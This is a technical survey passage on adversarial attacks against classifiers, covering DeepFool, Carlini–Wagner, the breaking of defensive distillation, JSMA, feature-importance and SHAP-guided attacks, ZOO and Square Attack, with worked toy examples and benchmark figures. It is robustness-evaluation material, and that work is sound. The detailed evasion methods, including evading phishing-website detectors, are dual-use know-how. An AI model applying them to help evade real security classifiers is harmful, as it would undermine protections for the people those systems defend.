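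Limits on the feature values can make the formula's answer invalid. Suppose the second feature of the toy SVM cannot exceed 1.5. DeepFool's answer (1.4, 1.8) breaks this limit, and clipping it to (1.4, 1.5) gives a score of 1.2, so the point keeps its original label. The nearest valid boundary point is (1, 1.5), at distance 1.118. In such cases the formula gives a lower bound on the distance.

### Several classes and curved boundaries

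With more than two classes, the label changes when any other class's score exceeds the current one's. DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class's boundary by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves towards the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the class with the second-highest score. For example, if one class is 2 points behind and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is 2 away. If another is 4 points behind and the gradient difference has length 4, its boundary is only 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards that class. This rule is exact for a linear SVM that assigns the label with the highest score, and it avoids the weakness of lowering the current class's score without regard to the others.

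On a neural network, gradients change from place to place, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. Compute all the class scores and their gradients at the current point.
2. Treat the scores as linear and find the nearest class boundary under that assumption.
3. Move to that boundary.
4. Stop if the network's label has changed, and otherwise return to step 1.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02.

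On the toy network, the score at x = 0 is 0.05 and the slope is −1. One step reaches the boundary at 0.05, and the overshoot takes the input to 0.051, where the label changes.

Computing a gradient for each of 1,000 classes would make step 1 slow, so implementations let the user limit how many classes to test. The published algorithm is also untargeted. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attacker cannot choose which wrong label results.

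Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. A kernel SVM shows how badly it can miss. Take an RBF kernel with γ = 1, one feature and a positive support vector at 0, with the negative support vectors too far away to matter:

g(x) = exp(−x²) − 0.5

At x = 0.1 the score is 0.490 and the slope is only −0.198, because the input is near the top of the bump. DeepFool's first step is 0.490/0.198 ≈ 2.47, which changes the label, so the attack stops and reports a distance of about 2.5. The boundary is at 0.833, only 0.733 from the input. For kernel SVMs and networks, a successful DeepFool run therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum distance.

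### How far DeepFool misses on networks

In their original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the input. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, this ratio averaged 0.20 with DeepFool and 1.0 with FGSM. For GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, it averaged 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM. FGSM was at a disadvantage because it is designed for L∞ and because the researchers used one ε for all images, chosen so that the network misclassified 90% of them, which gave most images a larger change than they needed.

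L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack, is a fairer comparison because it also minimises L2 distance. On the digit network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.20, compared with 0.25 for L-BFGS, and it took 110 milliseconds per image instead of more than 4 seconds.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, identified two reasons why DeepFool's changes are too large. First, DeepFool often stops well inside the wrong class's region, as in the kernel example. When they scaled the changes down, the share of images still fooling the network fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas the smallest possible change would stop working if shortened at all. Second, DeepFool's changes often point in the wrong direction, because they don't meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest line to a smooth boundary does.

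Their remedy alternates DeepFool with a correction. Once DeepFool has changed the label, the attack takes the gradient at the new point and projects the total change onto that direction, which removes the part perpendicular to it. It repeats both steps until the corrected point also has a different label. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the median L2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32, which is still very few.

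### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the search as a single optimisation problem and spend far more computation on it. Their attack is targeted: the attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for the closest input with that label. The condition "the label is t" has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a penalty that falls as the input approaches class t:

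minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

The constant c sets how much the penalty counts against the distance. The penalty compares logits:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, and it is positive until the target class wins. With κ = 0, the penalty then stops changing, so it no longer drives the attack further. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake at a greater distance from the original input.

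A full run has four steps:

1. Write the input as x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimise over v. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every v gives pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. For one value of c, minimise the objective with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser that adapts its step sizes.
3. If the result has label t, try a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one.
4. Return the closest successful input. For an untargeted result, repeat the attack for every wrong class and keep the closest.

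On the toy SVM, the score g can be used as the current class's lead. Moving a distance s against w lowers the score to 5 − 5s, so the objective is s² + c · max(5 − 5s, 0). With c = 0.2, the minimum is at s = 0.5, where the score is still 2.5, so the attack fails. With c ≥ 0.4, the minimum is at s = 1, which is DeepFool's point (1.4, 1.8). With κ = 5 and a large enough c, the minimum moves to s = 2, where the score is −5.

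This penalty also avoids the flatness of the SVM's hinge loss for confidently classified inputs. With κ = 1, the penalty equals the hinge loss for the *wrong* label minus a constant, and that loss has a nonzero slope wherever the classifier still assigns the original label.

On a neural network, the choice of c affects both the size of the change and whether the attack succeeds. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes, because the first steps moved toward the target class regardless of distance. They therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

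Carlini and Wagner also compared seven penalties on an undefended digit network, with random target classes. The penalty based on the lead in logits succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance of 3.47, while the one based on the lead in probabilities succeeded on only 44% of attempts. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, always succeeded but needed an average distance of 4.35. The tanh substitution mattered less, since ordinary projection onto the valid range gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than tanh. Clipping inside the objective gave 4.11.

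The Carlini–Wagner attack's extra computation produced much smaller changes than DeepFool's. Without a chosen target, its average L2 distance was 1.36 on digits, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. The distances were 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet. Changes this small can vanish when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner counted success only after rounding, and when rounding undid an attack, they repaired it by adjusting individual pixels.

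The distances are still upper bounds, since gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method for checking them on small digit networks. The method starts from a Carlini–Wagner example and uses Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, to search for the closest adversarial example. The test covered only ten images with nine target classes each, and some searches still ran out of time.

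### The L0 and L∞ versions

L0 counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at that pixel. They reset the pixel with the smallest estimate to its original value and keep it fixed in later runs. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, the last successful set of pixels is the answer, though it may not be the smallest possible set.

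The gradient of the L∞ norm is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows, then switches back, and makes little progress. The L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ by the amount it exceeds τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution.

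### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack partly to test a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network. The defence uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T:

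exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, often 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second network at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the gains from defensive distillation to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

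The small gradients came from the change of temperature. During training, softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to produce confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner measured an average sum of absolute logits of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. At T = 1, softmax uses the logits undivided, so a lead of 10 becomes about 1,000, and the rival class's probability falls from about 0.00005 to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability and the gradient both round to zero.

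The logits do not saturate. Their differences and the gradients of those differences are both 100 times larger, so the direction to the boundary is unchanged. In the Carlini–Wagner objective, the search over c compensates for the extra factor. DeepFool would also be unaffected if it ran on logits, because its step divides the score gap by the gradient and the factor cancels. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool failed on distilled networks because it used the probabilities.

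The first break needed only a small repair to an existing attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reduced the inputs to softmax again and made two other minor changes. The attack then reached its target class on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms:

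| Average distance to a random target class | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 | 16 | 19 |
| Digits, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Digits, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair for the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. They were still small, since an L2 change of 0.60 spread over the 3,072 values of an image averages about 3 levels out of 255.

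Varying the temperature gives stronger evidence. In the original work, raising T from 1 to 100 lowered the older attack's success rate on digits from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and how far their L2 attack had to move an input. Higher temperatures made the older attack fail more often without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs.

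Dividing the logits by T before softmax should restore the gradient for any attack. This made L-BFGS succeed, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a later paper on the defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version and proposes a variant.

### What the model has to supply

Both attacks need the class scores and their gradients. DeepFool needs a separate gradient for each candidate class. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs only the gradient of the difference between two scores at each step, which can be computed with one backward pass through a network.

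For a linear SVM, these gradients are the weight vectors, one per class, or a single w for two classes. If the software stores only the support vectors xᵢ, their labels yᵢ and their weights αᵢ, the attacker can compute w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. For a kernel SVM, the attacker also needs the kernel and its parameters. A two-class SVM has one score, g, so code written for several classes can use g and −g as the two class scores. The distance stays the same because the gap between the scores and the gradient of that gap both double. Probabilities fitted to the SVM's scores are a poor substitute for the scores themselves, since they can saturate as a network's do.

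A tree or forest has no such gradient. On the toy forest, DeepFool would have to divide a score of 3 by a gradient of length zero. Some programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid the error, but the step is then zero, so the input doesn't change. In the Carlini–Wagner objective, only the distance term has a nonzero gradient, and that term is smallest at the original input. Increasing c doesn't change the result, so the search ends without an adversarial example. Yet the forest's label changes at an L2 distance of about 0.071. Searching the stored splits can give exact minimum distances for trees, and ZOO, a score-based attack, reuses the Carlini–Wagner penalty with estimated gradients.

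### Where the two attacks rank now

Newer attacks find smaller changes than DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues scored L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, with a score of 1 meaning that an attack always matched the best known distance. The table compares DeepFool and the five library versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack with DDN, a 2019 attack that tied for the top average score of 0.93. DDN controls the length of each step regardless of the gradient's size. It shrinks the allowed distance after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

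| Network | DeepFool (Foolbox) | Carlini–Wagner, worst to best version | DDN (Foolbox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.67 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.98 |
| Certified defence | 0.58 | 0.44–0.60 | 0.89 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 0.27 | 0.45–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.01 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 0.50 | 0.69–0.96 | 0.97 |

DeepFool's average of 0.41 put it among the five worst L2 attacks. On the network that obscures its gradients, it eventually changed the label of every image but scored almost nothing because the distances were far too large. An evaluator who checked only the 100% success rate would miss the problem.

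The best Carlini–Wagner implementations came close to DDN on three of the five networks, but results varied widely between libraries. On the confidence-calibrated network, implementations of nominally the same algorithm scored from 0.45 to 0.95. Some compute the gradients of the two logits separately, so they reach the query limit sooner.

That allowance especially disadvantages the Carlini–Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and shortened the Carlini–Wagner search to fit, whereas the original design allows 200,000 steps. Its scores therefore reflect its performance on a modern budget and may understate what a full run would find. DeepFool stopped after about 160 passes on the undefended network, leaving most of its allowance unused.

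Both attacks were among the five worst for L∞, with average scores of 0.63 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.47 for DeepFool, while a targeted version of Auto-PGD scored 0.98. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, still describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as state of the art. The image results do not support that description, though rankings on images may not carry over to tabular data.

More recent work combines attacks, since any of them may find the closest adversarial example for a particular input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) divides a fixed number of queries among several minimum-distance attacks and keeps the smallest distance found for each image. It tests the combinations on 13 defended networks that were not used to choose them. For L2, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566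 queries to test a single perturbation budget. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 queries because running them longer rarely improved the result.

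## Saliency-map attacks

Some attackers can change only a few features, but by large amounts, so they must choose which ones. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for this L0 setting. JSMA uses derivatives to score how much changing each feature would push the input toward a chosen wrong class, changes the highest-scoring features, and repeats. Later attacks replace the derivatives with feature-importance scores, which also exist for trees.

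### How JSMA picks features

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, with one row for each class score Fⱼ and one column for each feature xᵢ. For a target class t, JSMA computes two numbers per feature:

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and βᵢ = Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j ≠ t

So αᵢ is the rate at which the target's score rises with the feature, and βᵢ is the combined rate for all the other classes. The saliency of feature i is

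S(x, t)ᵢ = αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

A feature is worth raising only if this increases the target class's score and lowers the other classes' combined score. A second map reverses both conditions to identify features to lower.

The two conditions would be the same with softmax probabilities, which sum to 1, so that βᵢ = −αᵢ. Papernot and colleagues use logits instead because softmax produces extreme derivatives. With logits the conditions are separate, and very few single pixels meet both. The attack therefore searches over pairs of pixels, adding the two α values and the two β values. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meets both.

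The full attack works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current point.
2. Find the pair of available features with the highest saliency.
3. Change both features by a step θ.
4. Remove any feature that has reached the end of its range.
5. Stop if the label is now t, if the attack has used up its allowance of changed features, or if no features remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Papernot and colleagues set θ = 1, so each chosen pixel becomes fully white in one step. The attack never undoes an earlier choice, so it can change more pixels than necessary.

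### The digit experiment and the cost of pairs

Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to try to make a handwritten-digit network misread 30,000 images as each of the nine wrong digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful examples changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. Lowering pixel values instead of raising them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. In a separate test, people correctly read 95.3% of the original digits and about 90% of the altered ones when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed.

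The success rate depends on how the network was trained. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same limit on a more accurate network of the same design. The attack succeeded on 87.34% of attempts and changed 44.6 pixels on average. On a second, less accurate network, it succeeded on 96.7%, close to the original result.

JSMA's pair search takes a lot of computation on large inputs. A digit image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of colour values, and a 299 × 299 colour image has about 36 billion. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet for this reason. When they removed the pair search, JSMA's success rate fell sharply, whereas their own L0 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image they tried.

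Adding classes adds less computation. The Jacobian gains a row for each class, but the saliency map needs only the gradient of the target class's score and the gradient of the sum of the other classes' scores. Two backward passes can compute both, however many classes there are.

### Linear SVMs: the largest weight may be the wrong choice

A linear SVM has the same Jacobian at every input, so JSMA needs to rank the features only once. With two classes, the scores are g and −g, so β = −α and JSMA does not need to search over pairs of features. The saliency of feature i is then wᵢ², provided that the feature changes in the direction that raises the target class's score. This ranking does not account for how far each feature can still change.

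JSMA can change more features than necessary. In the toy SVM, with w = (3, −4), b = 3 and input (2, 1), suppose that x₁ cannot go below 0 and x₂ cannot go above 1.5. To change the label, the attacker has to bring the score down from 5 to below zero. A version of JSMA that can both raise and lower features starts with x₂, which has saliency 16 against 9 for x₁. But x₂ reaches its limit at 1.5, where the score is still 3, so the attack has to change x₁ as well. Lowering x₁ to 0 would have been enough on its own, since it gives a score of −1.

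The gap can be much larger. Suppose the score is 1.5, ten features have weight 1 but can each change by only 0.1, and an eleventh has weight 0.9 and can change by 2. JSMA changes all eleven, although changing the eleventh alone would be enough.

For a two-class linear SVM whose features have separate limits, an attacker can easily compute exactly the fewest features that must change to flip the label. The attacker multiplies each |wᵢ| by the distance that feature i can still move in the helpful direction, sorts these products from largest to smallest, and changes features in that order until the total exceeds the score's absolute value.

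Combey and colleagues add the same correction to JSMA for networks. Their Taylor JSMA multiplies each derivative by how far the feature can still move. It also weights the derivative of each rival class by that class's probability, so that unlikely classes have little influence. On the digit test set, the probability weights alone raised success from 87.34% to 96.98%. Adding the correction for remaining room raised it to 98.68% and cut the average number of changed pixels from 38.1 to 35.5. Most of the gain came from the probability weights, perhaps because most pixels in a digit image start out black and so have the same room to move.

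### Kernel SVMs and networks: recomputing the map

On a kernel SVM or a neural network, the derivatives change with the input, so JSMA has to recompute the saliency map after every step. Where an RBF kernel's gradient rounds to zero, no feature meets the sign conditions, so JSMA cannot choose one.

Large steps can also overshoot, as they can in FGSM. On the toy network, θ = 1 moves the input from 0 to 1, past all the adversarial examples. The attack then removes the feature and fails, whereas a step of 0.1 would have succeeded.

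*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) makes the search more flexible: at each step it can raise or lower features and aim for any wrong class. Combey and colleagues compared untargeted versions on 1,000 images of road signs:

| Attack | Success | Average values changed | Seconds for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Untargeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
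| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal JSMA with probability weights | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the fewest values but took three days. JSMA and its variants remain useful as quick tests on small inputs.

### Trees: importance scores instead of derivatives

Like the other gradient attacks, JSMA is undefined for trees: with every derivative at zero, no pair of features can meet the sign conditions.

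Trees do have feature-importance scores, such as how well a feature's splits separate the classes. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) uses such a score to rank the features once for the whole data set. The attack, FIGA, scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and moves the top n features towards the target class's average values. It changes each of them by the same amount, and before clipping these changes add up to ε times the sum of the input's feature values. FIGA needs the class averages but no gradients or access to the model, although Gressel and colleagues chose the best settings for each model by testing them against it.

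On the main data set of phishing websites, FIGA evaded logistic regression every time at ε = 0.246 and a neural network at ε = 0.57. It also evaded a decision tree (98.7%), a random forest (96.2%) and XGBoost (99.5%), but only at ε = 4.0, the largest value tested. At that setting, the attack tries to change the features by four times their combined value. Tree-based models were not always so much harder to evade. On a smaller phishing data set, FIGA evaded both XGBoost and logistic regression at ε = 0.491.

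### What a SHAP value measures

SHAP values explain a single prediction by dividing it among the features. They are based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. Write v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known and the rest vary as they do in some background data. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

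where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This is the average change in expected output when feature i becomes known, over all orders in which the features could be revealed. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

If the toy forest's two features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its average score is 0.2. At the input (0.45, 0.25), SHAP assigns −1.8 to x₁ and −1.4 to x₂, which brings the average down to the actual score of −3. SHAP therefore ranks x₁ first, even though the forest's gradient is zero.

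However, a SHAP value differs from a slope. For a linear model with independent features, the slope is wᵢ, while the SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average. A feature at its average therefore gets a value of zero, whatever its weight. The SHAP value can also have the opposite sign to the slope. If the toy SVM's features average (1, 2), the input (2, 1) has SHAP values of 3 and 4. Both are positive, but the attacker has to lower x₁ and raise x₂ to reduce the score.

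A feature is irrelevant if no minimal set of changes that flips the label includes it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, for Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) concludes that, for L0 attacks, the Shapley order has no fixed relation to the smallest set of features that an attacker needs to change.

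### The SHAP-guided attack of Kazoom and colleagues

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, nevertheless report very high success with an attack guided by SHAP values. They posted the paper in September 2025, and Kazoom withdrew it on 23 November with only the comment "Paper revision". Their main description has four stages:

1. Compute SHAP values for the input.
2. Make random changes, favouring features with large absolute SHAP values, and widen the search until the label changes.
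3. Use binary search to find a point close to the boundary.
4. Move features back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

| Model | Targeted success across five data sets | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 95.73–100% | 3.27–10 |
| Random forest | 95.92–100% | 3.56–10 |
| XGBoost | 95.84–100% | 5.63–10 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 96.05–100% | 3.87–10 |
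| Logistic regression | 95.68–100% | 4.82–10 |

These figures are little evidence of robustness or its absence because Kazoom and colleagues give no perturbation sizes. They used a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations, so repeated steps on one feature could add up to 1. That is the whole range if the features run from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't state their scale. With no size limit, an attacker could replace the input with a genuine example of the target class and succeed against any classifier that recognises it. The paper does define a distance, but it weights each feature by its absolute SHAP value, so a feature with a SHAP value of zero could change by any amount without increasing the distance.

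Some of the reported successes may not be classifier errors. In the Balance-Scale data set, the task is to predict which way a scale tips from the weight and distance on each side. If the left side has weight 2 at distance 3 and the right has weight 5 at distance 1, the scale tips left, by 6 to 5. Moving the right weight to distance 2 makes it tip right, by 10 to 6, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. Kazoom and colleagues report 100% attack success on this data set for every model but do not report checking whether the true label had changed.

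The iteration counts are odd too. On two of the data sets, the attack averages exactly 10 iterations, the maximum, against each of the five models in the table. Every attempt must therefore have used all ten, although the attack is meant to stop once it succeeds.

It is also unclear which algorithm produced the results, because an appendix gives a different rule, which moves the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value in the direction of that value's sign. On the toy forest at (0.45, 0.25), using the score for class +1, this rule lowers x₁ and never changes the label, although raising x₁ past 0.6 would. A forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, but Kazoom and colleagues justify the rule by saying that it is undefined almost everywhere.

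### Is the attack label-only?

Kazoom and colleagues call their attack label-only, but they don't explain how they computed the SHAP values. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists model-specific methods, including TreeSHAP, which reads the stored trees, and LinearSHAP, which reads a linear model's weights. Either would make the attack white-box. Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), works on any model by fitting a weighted regression to repeated evaluations of it. It normally uses the model's scores, but an attacker with only labels could code the predicted class as 1 and all others as 0.

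That would keep the attack label-only but require many more queries. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives 1,000 queries per input as an example for Shapley values and similar methods, whereas Kazoom and colleagues report three to ten iterations but no total query count. An attacker could instead compute SHAP values on a substitute model, but the attack would then depend on how closely the substitute matches the target.

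Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) call their SHAP attack white-box in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*. It caused more errors than FGSM on three of four image data sets, for example 73% against 52% on animal faces. They matched the attacks by how visible the changes looked, not by a norm, so these figures don't show which attack needs the smaller change.

None of this establishes that SHAP values help. A direct test would replace the SHAP ranking with a random one and keep everything else the same. *Cutpurse* (2026) ran this test for model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to build a copy of a model. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, using the SHAP ranking instead of a random one changed the copy's agreement with the original by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). The largest gains were on a decision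 tree (9.8 points) and a random forest (6.9 points), both on the same data set, where logistic regression lost 11.2 points. SHAP rankings might therefore help against some tree-based models, but Kazoom and colleagues do not report the comparison with random rankings needed to show this for evasion.

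## Score-based attacks: ZOO and Square Attack

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can't read its gradient, but can change the input and see how the scores change. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient from tiny changes to the input, then follows it. Square Attack makes large random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a wrong label. Both work well on neural networks. On tree ensembles, ZOO's changes are usually too small to affect any score.

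### ZOO: estimating one slope at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, started from the Carlini–Wagner attack and replaced the two parts that need access to the inside of the network. The first is the gradient. For each feature i, they measure the loss f slightly above and slightly below the current value:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ changes feature i alone, and h is 0.0001. This is a finite difference, and each one takes two queries.

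The second part is the logits. ZOO's attacker sees only probabilities F, so the attack compares their logarithms. For an input with original class y, the untargeted version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( log F(x′)_y − max over i ≠ y of log F(x′)ᵢ , −κ )

Chen and colleagues added the logarithm because one class's probability is often much larger than all the others. With a softmax output, the difference between two log probabilities also equals the difference between the two logits, since the softmax denominator cancels. ZOO therefore has the same objective as the white-box attack, unless a probability rounds to zero, as it can on a network with defensive distillation.

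Estimating the whole gradient would be very expensive. The ImageNet classifier Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so one full gradient would need 536,406 queries. ZOO updates a few features at a time instead:

1. Pick 128 features at random.
2. Estimate the slope for each, which takes 256 queries.
3. Take one Adam step on those features.
4. Repeat until the loss stops falling or the iterations run out.

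Chen and colleagues also tried Newton steps, which use an estimate of the curvature, but Adam was usually faster and found smaller changes.

On small images, the estimated gradients worked nearly as well as real ones. Every untargeted ZOO attack succeeded on digits and on CIFAR-10, with average L2 distances of 1.50 and 0.20, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. But ZOO needed up to 256,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image for each value of c, and the search tried up to nine values.

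For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched for a 32 × 32 colour pattern and enlarged it to fit the image, which cut the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. With up to 384,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of images, and its changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's. In one deliberately hard case, they tried to get a picture of a bagel labelled "grand piano" by enlarging the pattern in stages and concentrating on regions where earlier changes had been large. The attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

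### Square Attack: random changes at full size

Square Attack doesn't estimate slopes at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, observed that successful L∞ attacks usually change nearly every pixel by the full budget ε, either up or down. They therefore search only among such changes, which are the corners of the allowed box:

1. Start with vertical stripes, raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by ε at random.
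2. Pick a random square in the image. In each colour channel, set the whole square to ε above or ε below the original values.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The first squares cover about 5% of the image, and this share halves eight times over a run of 10,000 queries. The attack clips any value outside the valid pixel range.

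Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images. Successful runs averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough. These counts are thousands of times lower than ZOO's, but the tasks differ because Square Attack stops at the first success within a fixed budget, while ZOO looks for the smallest L2 change.

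Square Attack can also succeed where misleading gradients weaken PGD. Its L2 version keeps the L2 norm of the perturbation at ε and moves part of the perturbation from one window of the image to another. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on digit-recognition networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks. At an L2 budget of 2.5, robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack.

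Under the L∞ budget used in training, however, fifty runs of 20,000 queries each left 88.25% robust accuracy, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack at the time. Square Attack is therefore a useful check on gradient attacks, and the AutoAttack suite includes it.

### From image squares to table columns

Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks because convolutional filters process small square patches of the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more of these patches than any other shape.

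The columns of a table have no spatial layout. A byte count may be next to a port number only because someone stored them in that order. The natural replacement for a square is a random subset of columns, with each value in it raised or lowered by ε from its original. If a program instead treats each row as an image one pixel high, its "squares" are runs of neighbouring columns, and the result may depend on the column order.

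When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of randomly scattered pixels, and gave each value an independent sign, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. The attack still succeeded on every image. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used a similar method on boosted trees in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Their "cube attack" changes random subsets of features and keeps a change if the model's margin falls.

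Searching only the corners is more likely to miss adversarial examples for trees than for image classifiers. Suppose a tree gives the wrong label only when a feature lies between 0.50 and 0.52, and the input's value is 0.45. A budget of 0.06 moves the value to 0.51 and the attack succeeds, but a budget of 0.10 moves it to 0.55 and the attack fails. An evaluator who tests several budgets should therefore count a success at a small budget as a success at every larger one.

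### Linear and kernel SVMs

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO only on neural networks, though they note that it can attack any classifier with the same kind of inputs and outputs. On a linear SVM, ZOO's gradient estimates are exact apart from rounding. Moving x₁ from 1.9999 to 2.0001 raises the toy SVM's score by 0.0006, and dividing by 0.0002 gives the weight, 3. Two more queries give the weight of x₂, −4, and one at the original input gives b. After these five queries, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute exact minimum distances to the decision boundary.

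Some SVM software converts the score into a probability with a sigmoid. ZOO's logarithms undo the sigmoid, so the loss is again linear in the score.

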